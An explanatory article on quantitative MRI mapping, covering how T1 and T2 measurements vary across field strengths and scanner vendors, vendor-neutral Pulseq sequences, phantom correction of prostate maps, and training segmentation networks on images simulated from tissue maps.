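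MP2RAGE extends the MPRAGE sequence by collecting two images, S₁ and S₂, at different times after each inversion. Software combines them as S₁S₂ / (S₁² + S₂²), which cancels the effects of coil sensitivity and proton density, then looks up the T1 that matches the result. A whole-brain scan with 1 mm voxels typically takes eight to ten minutes.

A multi-echo scan measures T2 by recording a series of echoes after each excitation, such as 32 echoes at 10 ms intervals. This takes 21 minutes with a TR of 5 seconds and one line of k-space per repetition. A scan with five echoes, larger voxels and strong acceleration can take less than two minutes.

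MR fingerprinting changes the settings throughout the scan. In the brain sequence of Griesler and colleagues, 1,000 pulses with varying flip angles and repetition times follow an inversion, so each combination of T1 and T2 produces its own signal curve. A computer simulates the curves for many combinations and gives each voxel the T1 and T2 of the closest match. Their heart version collects one slice over 16 heartbeats, or about 16 seconds, and reconstructing a slice took 19 minutes on a desktop computer.

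### Field strength changes the maps

West, Blystad and colleagues (2013), in *Application of Quantitative MRI for Brain Tissue Segmentation*, scanned ten healthy young adults on a 1.5T and a 3T Philips scanner with the same six-minute sequence, which measures T1, T2 and proton density together. They measured typical values for pure white matter, grey matter and fluid, simulated mixtures of these tissues, and built a lookup grid that converts each voxel's three values into tissue fractions.

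Each field strength needed a separate grid. Average T1 in white matter rose from about 617 ms at 1.5T to 725 ms at 3T, and in the frontal cortex it rose from 1,235 to 1,299 ms. A network trained on 1.5T maps would therefore receive unfamiliar values at 3T, even if the measurements were perfect.

Even with separate grids, the volumes differed between 1.5T and 3T. White matter measured 66 ml (13%) larger at 3T, grey matter 40 ml (5%) smaller and fluid 29 ml (20%) smaller. Repeat scans on one machine normally differ by less than 10 ml for white matter at 1.5T and 29 ml at 3T, so scan-to-scan variation can't explain the white matter difference. But intracranial volume differed by only 0.2%, compared with the 7% that Heinen and colleagues found with FreeSurfer on weighted images.

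Much of the disagreement was in deep structures such as the thalamus and putamen, where the program found more grey matter at 1.5T and more white matter at 3T. West and colleagues suspect that iron is the cause, because it affects relaxation more strongly at higher field. Their grey matter values came from the frontal cortex, so a single correction for field strength would not fit iron-rich regions. They used only one scanner at each field strength, so they could not separate the effect of field strength from other differences between the scanners.

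### How much T1 and T2 measurements disagree

The International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine (ISMRM) held a challenge in which research teams measured T1 with the same published inversion-recovery protocol. Boudreau, Karakuzu and colleagues, in *Phantom Results of the ISMRM Joint RRSG–qMRSG Reproducibility Challenge on T1 mapping*, analysed 41 phantom datasets from 20 sites with GE, Philips and Siemens scanners, all but one at 3T. For T1 values like those of the brain, most errors were below 10%, but four sites had larger ones. The later analysis in *Repeat it without me* (2024) also covers people. It gives the spread of T1 as a share of the mean:

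| | Between submissions | Within a submission |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Front of the corpus callosum (white matter) | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| Cortex | 16% | 6.9% |

The paper attributes the gap between the two columns to missing detail in the published protocol. The cortex is also thin, so small differences in resolution or in the placement of the measured region change how much fluid and white matter that region includes. Grey and white matter would rarely be confused because of a 6% spread, since their T1 values differ by far more, but a spread that size could easily hide a disease that changes T1 by a few per cent.

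Faster methods of measuring tissue properties are less accurate. *Multi-site, multi-platform comparison of MRI T1 measurement using the system phantom* tested 27 scanners and found small errors with inversion recovery but much larger ones with the faster variable flip angle method.

Teixeira and colleagues trace part of the problem to hydrogen bound to large molecules. Its signal fades before the scanner can record it, but radio pulses disturb it, and it passes the disturbance on to nearby water. This magnetization transfer depends on the power of the pulses, which differs between vendors and between flip angles. They scanned three healthy men on GE, Philips and Siemens 3T machines. These are the largest differences between vendors in white matter T1 for one of the men, across six choices of flip angles:

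| Sequence settings | Difference between vendors |
|---|---|
| Each vendor's own | 14.7–25.6% |
| Same method of removing leftover signal between pulses | 11.4–17.5% |
| Same method and same pulse power | 2.0–4.2% |

In one man, choosing different flip angles on a single scanner changed measured T1 by up to 18.3% with the vendors' pulses but by at most 4.0% with matched power. Results were similar in the other two men, but the test included only three people at one institution. The salt solutions in common T1 phantoms contain no bound hydrogen, so a scanner can pass a phantom test and still give different T1 values from other scanners in the brain.

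T1 measurements can agree well between sites under favourable conditions. In *Multi-site comparison of parametric T1 and T2 mapping*, the same volunteers had an average heart T1 of 1,207, 1,207 and 1,219 ms at three sites in a Berlin research network. But even with a shared method, measurements can shift when a hospital's own scanner changes. *Rethinking MRI as a measurement device through modular and portable pipelines* (Karakuzu, Blostein and colleagues, 2025) cites shifts in T1 of up to 30% after a scanner upgrade. Researchers in the field concede in *The relaxometry hype cycle* (2023) that they have not delivered the reproducible measurements they promised.

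### Running one open sequence on every scanner

Hospitals often can't match their mapping protocols even when they try. *Cross‐Vendor Validation of Proton Density Fat Fraction and T1 Mapping* (2026) compares GE, Philips, Siemens and Canon scanners whose settings could not all be matched, and one Philips system lacked the T1 sequence. Vendor-neutral sequences avoid this by running the same pulses on different makes of scanner. Pulseq, an open format, stores the timing and shape of every pulse in a file that scanners from several vendors can run.

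Karakuzu's team published the first evidence in 2022 that a vendor-neutral sequence can reduce bias between vendors. Their review reports a reduction of up to 23% for MTsat, a map of magnetization transfer, although the sequence ran on a proprietary operating system. Later work with Pulseq cut the standard error of diffusion measurements nearly 2.5-fold.

Griesler and colleagues ran nearly identical Pulseq fingerprinting sequences on phantoms, using Siemens scanners at three field strengths and 3T scanners from GE and United Imaging. At 3T, the error averaged 0.11% for T1 and −1.63% for T2, with standard deviations of 3.12% and 10.01%. Agreement was good for T1, but they ran no vendor sequences for comparison, so the test can't show how much Pulseq helped.

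Griesler and colleagues also scanned people only on Siemens machines. In white matter at 3T, their brain sequence gave a T1 of 939 ms and a T2 of 43 ms, whereas West and colleagues measured about 725 ms and 73 ms. The two studies scanned different volunteers, but healthy brains don't vary that much. Griesler and colleagues acknowledge that their T2 may be too low, and their simulation did not model magnetization transfer.

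*An Open‐Source, Reproducible MRI Data Acquisition and Reconstruction Workflow Using Pulseq* shows how a small difference in a vendor's sequence can change an entire weighted image. The structural similarity (SSIM) between one vendor's MPRAGE image and the Pulseq version was 88% in a phantom but only 50% in a person. The vendor's sequence did not suppress fat, so the bright scalp took up much of the brightness scale and left the brain dark.

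### Correcting fast prostate maps with a phantom

A hospital can also keep its vendor's sequence and measure its error. In *Cross-Scanner Harmonization of AI/DL Accelerated Quantitative Bi-Parametric Prostate MRI*, Malyarenko, Swanson and colleagues (2025) added T2 and ADC mapping to the examinations of six men with prostate cancer, on a 3T Siemens and a 3T Philips scanner. The vendors' neural network reconstruction let them collect five echo times and four b-values in under six minutes, compared with about 15 minutes for the usual T2-weighted and diffusion scans.

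For each man, they also scanned a gel phantom with known T2 and ADC values, using the same settings as for his scan. They then subtracted the error measured in the phantom from the average value in his tumour. Errors in T2 were between −7 and +5 ms on the Philips scanner but between −37 and +14 ms on the Siemens scanner. The Siemens errors were larger because its reconstruction worked only with echo-planar imaging, which distorts more than the spin echoes used on the Philips scanner. The neural networks added no detectable error.

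The apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) was about 0.37 × 10⁻³ mm²/s too low on both scanners, which is more than half the difference between metastatic and ordinary lymph nodes in the study by Noto and colleagues. The error arose because the ADC came from a single exponential fitted to four b-values, while the reference was fitted with a more detailed curve. After correction, the average difference from the reference in four visible tumours fell from 0.42 to 0.07 × 10⁻³ mm²/s. Because the scanners shared this error, correcting it improved accuracy more than agreement between vendors.

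No man in the analysis had a tumour measured on both machines, so the study can't show whether a patient would get the same corrected values on both. Subtracting an average also leaves texture unchanged, and a detector that uses whole images may depend on texture.

### Estimating maps from ordinary scans

Most hospital archives contain no quantitative scans. In *Quantitative Mapping from Conventional MRI Using Self-Supervised Physics-Guided Deep Learning*, Van Lune, Mandija and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate T1, T2 and proton density from ordinary T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR scans. They used 4,121 examinations of 1,786 people, all done at one Dutch hospital on four models of 3T Philips scanner.

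Training needs no measured maps. The network outputs three maps, and the signal equations turn them back into weighted images using the TR, TE and other settings in each header. Training reduces the difference between these images and the real ones. Since the nominal TE misrepresents long echo trains, the team multiplied the FLAIR echo time by 0.42, changing 280 ms to 118 ms.

Three images give three equations for the three tissue properties, but each image also has an unknown scale. To constrain the scale, the team calculated a reference value by assuming that white matter has a T1 of 850 ms and a T2 of 70 ms, and let the fitted scale differ from it by up to 20%. The network's average white matter values were 834 and 69 ms, but their agreement with published values comes partly from this assumption.

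Average values for grey and white matter varied by at most 1.1% between the scanner models and between nine groups of protocols, but the protocols were similar. For example, every T2-weighted scan had a TE of 80 ms. Comparing individual voxels is a harder test. In a volunteer scanned twice with different settings, the average difference was 6.9% for T1 and 2.9% for T2. In four patients scanned twice within three months, three of them on different scanner models, it was 10 to 15% for T1 and 4 to 6% for T2. With dedicated mapping sequences, Gracien, Maiworm and colleagues found differences of at most 5.2% for both T1 and T2 in *How stable is quantitative MRI?* (2020).

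Van Lune and colleagues did not test other vendors, hospitals or field strengths. When they trained on several types of sequence for the same weighting, the maps from the same person no longer agreed, which suggests the method may work poorly at hospitals with mixed protocols. *A Physics-Driven Neural Network with Parameter Embedding for Generating Quantitative MR Maps* (2025) included scans from another vendor, for which a similar network gave values in the normal range. However, there were no measured maps of those scans to check the values against voxel by voxel.

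### Whether maps help a network transfer

Few studies directly compare models given maps with models given weighted images, and none of the mapping studies above does so. West and colleagues segmented the brain from maps at two field strengths, but they did not run a program on weighted images of the same people. The other studies measured how well the maps themselves agreed. The argument that models transfer better when given maps is therefore based mostly on physics.

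The evidence on ADC is mixed. It separated lymph nodes well in Noto's study, but it did not make Li's prostate detector robust to unfamiliar b-values. To settle the question, researchers would have to collect both maps and weighted images from the same people on several vendors' scanners, train the same network on each type of input from one vendor, and compare how much accuracy each version lost on the others. The maps' advantage would have to be large enough to justify the extra scan time.

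### Simulating training images from maps

Developers can also use maps to generate training images, which doesn't require hospitals to change their scans. Once a developer has T1, T2 and proton density maps of a brain, the signal equation gives the weighted image for any TR and TE. The outline of each structure stays the same, so one labelled brain can supply images at many settings.

*Physics-informed brain MRI segmentation* (2020) describes 121 simulated scans per person, with TR between 15 and 100 ms, TE between 4 and 10 ms and flip angles between 15 and 75 degrees. A network that received the settings with each image produced more consistent volume measurements than one that received only the image. *The role of MRI physics in brain segmentation CNNs* (2021) builds on this with maps from 27 people. The test images came from the same equations as the training images, so the task was easier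 than segmenting real scans.

Chalcroft, Crinion and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Agnostic Stroke Lesion Segmentation Using Physics-Constrained Synthetic Data*, tested the idea on real scans. Their baseline network trained on real T1-weighted scans from ATLAS, a stroke collection. A second network, qATLAS, trained on images simulated from maps that another network had estimated from those same scans. Synth trained on brains with random tissue brightness, as SynthSeg does. The last network, qSynth, used random but physically plausible T1, T2* (a T2 that includes the effect of an uneven field) and proton density values for each tissue, and simulated scans from them. These are the median Dice scores for stroke lesions:

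| Test scans | Baseline | qATLAS | Synth | qSynth | qSynth and real scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, T1-weighted | 0.575 | 0.508 | 0.197 | 0.294 | 0.501 |
| ARC, T1-weighted | 0.752 | 0.710 | 0.467 | 0.394 | 0.683 |
| ARC, T2-weighted | 0.000 | 0.395 | 0.626 | 0.674 | 0.691 |
| ARC, FLAIR | 0.122 | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.344 | 0.382 |
| British hospitals, T2-weighted | 0.000 | 0.085 | 0.204 | 0.304 | 0.288 |
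| British hospitals, FLAIR | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.309 |

ARC is a separate dataset of people with long-standing strokes. The baseline network scored well on ARC's T1-weighted scans but failed on its T2-weighted ones, much like the pancreas networks that Peng and colleagues tested. Simulation recovered much of that loss. But qATLAS did poorly on FLAIR, probably because a single T1-weighted scan contains too little information to estimate T2*.

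The baseline and qSynth also had different training data. qSynth used 2,579 brains with several labelled tissues, while the baseline used 419 with only the lesion marked. Comparing Synth with qSynth better isolates the effect of physically plausible values, because both used the same brains and labels. These values raised Dice by 0.03 to 0.25 on the T2-weighted and FLAIR scans in the table but lowered it by 0.07 on ARC's T1-weighted scans. Chalcroft and colleagues suggest that their simple lesion model doesn't capture how varied strokes look on T1-weighted images.

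Better source maps might help, and *Physics-informed self-supervised generation of digital brain MRI phantoms from weighted images* (2026) describes how to make them from weighted scans without measured maps or outlines. Training on simulated images also worsened performance on familiar images, so a hospital that scans stroke patients only with T1-weighted sequences like those in ATLAS would have done best with the network trained on real scans.
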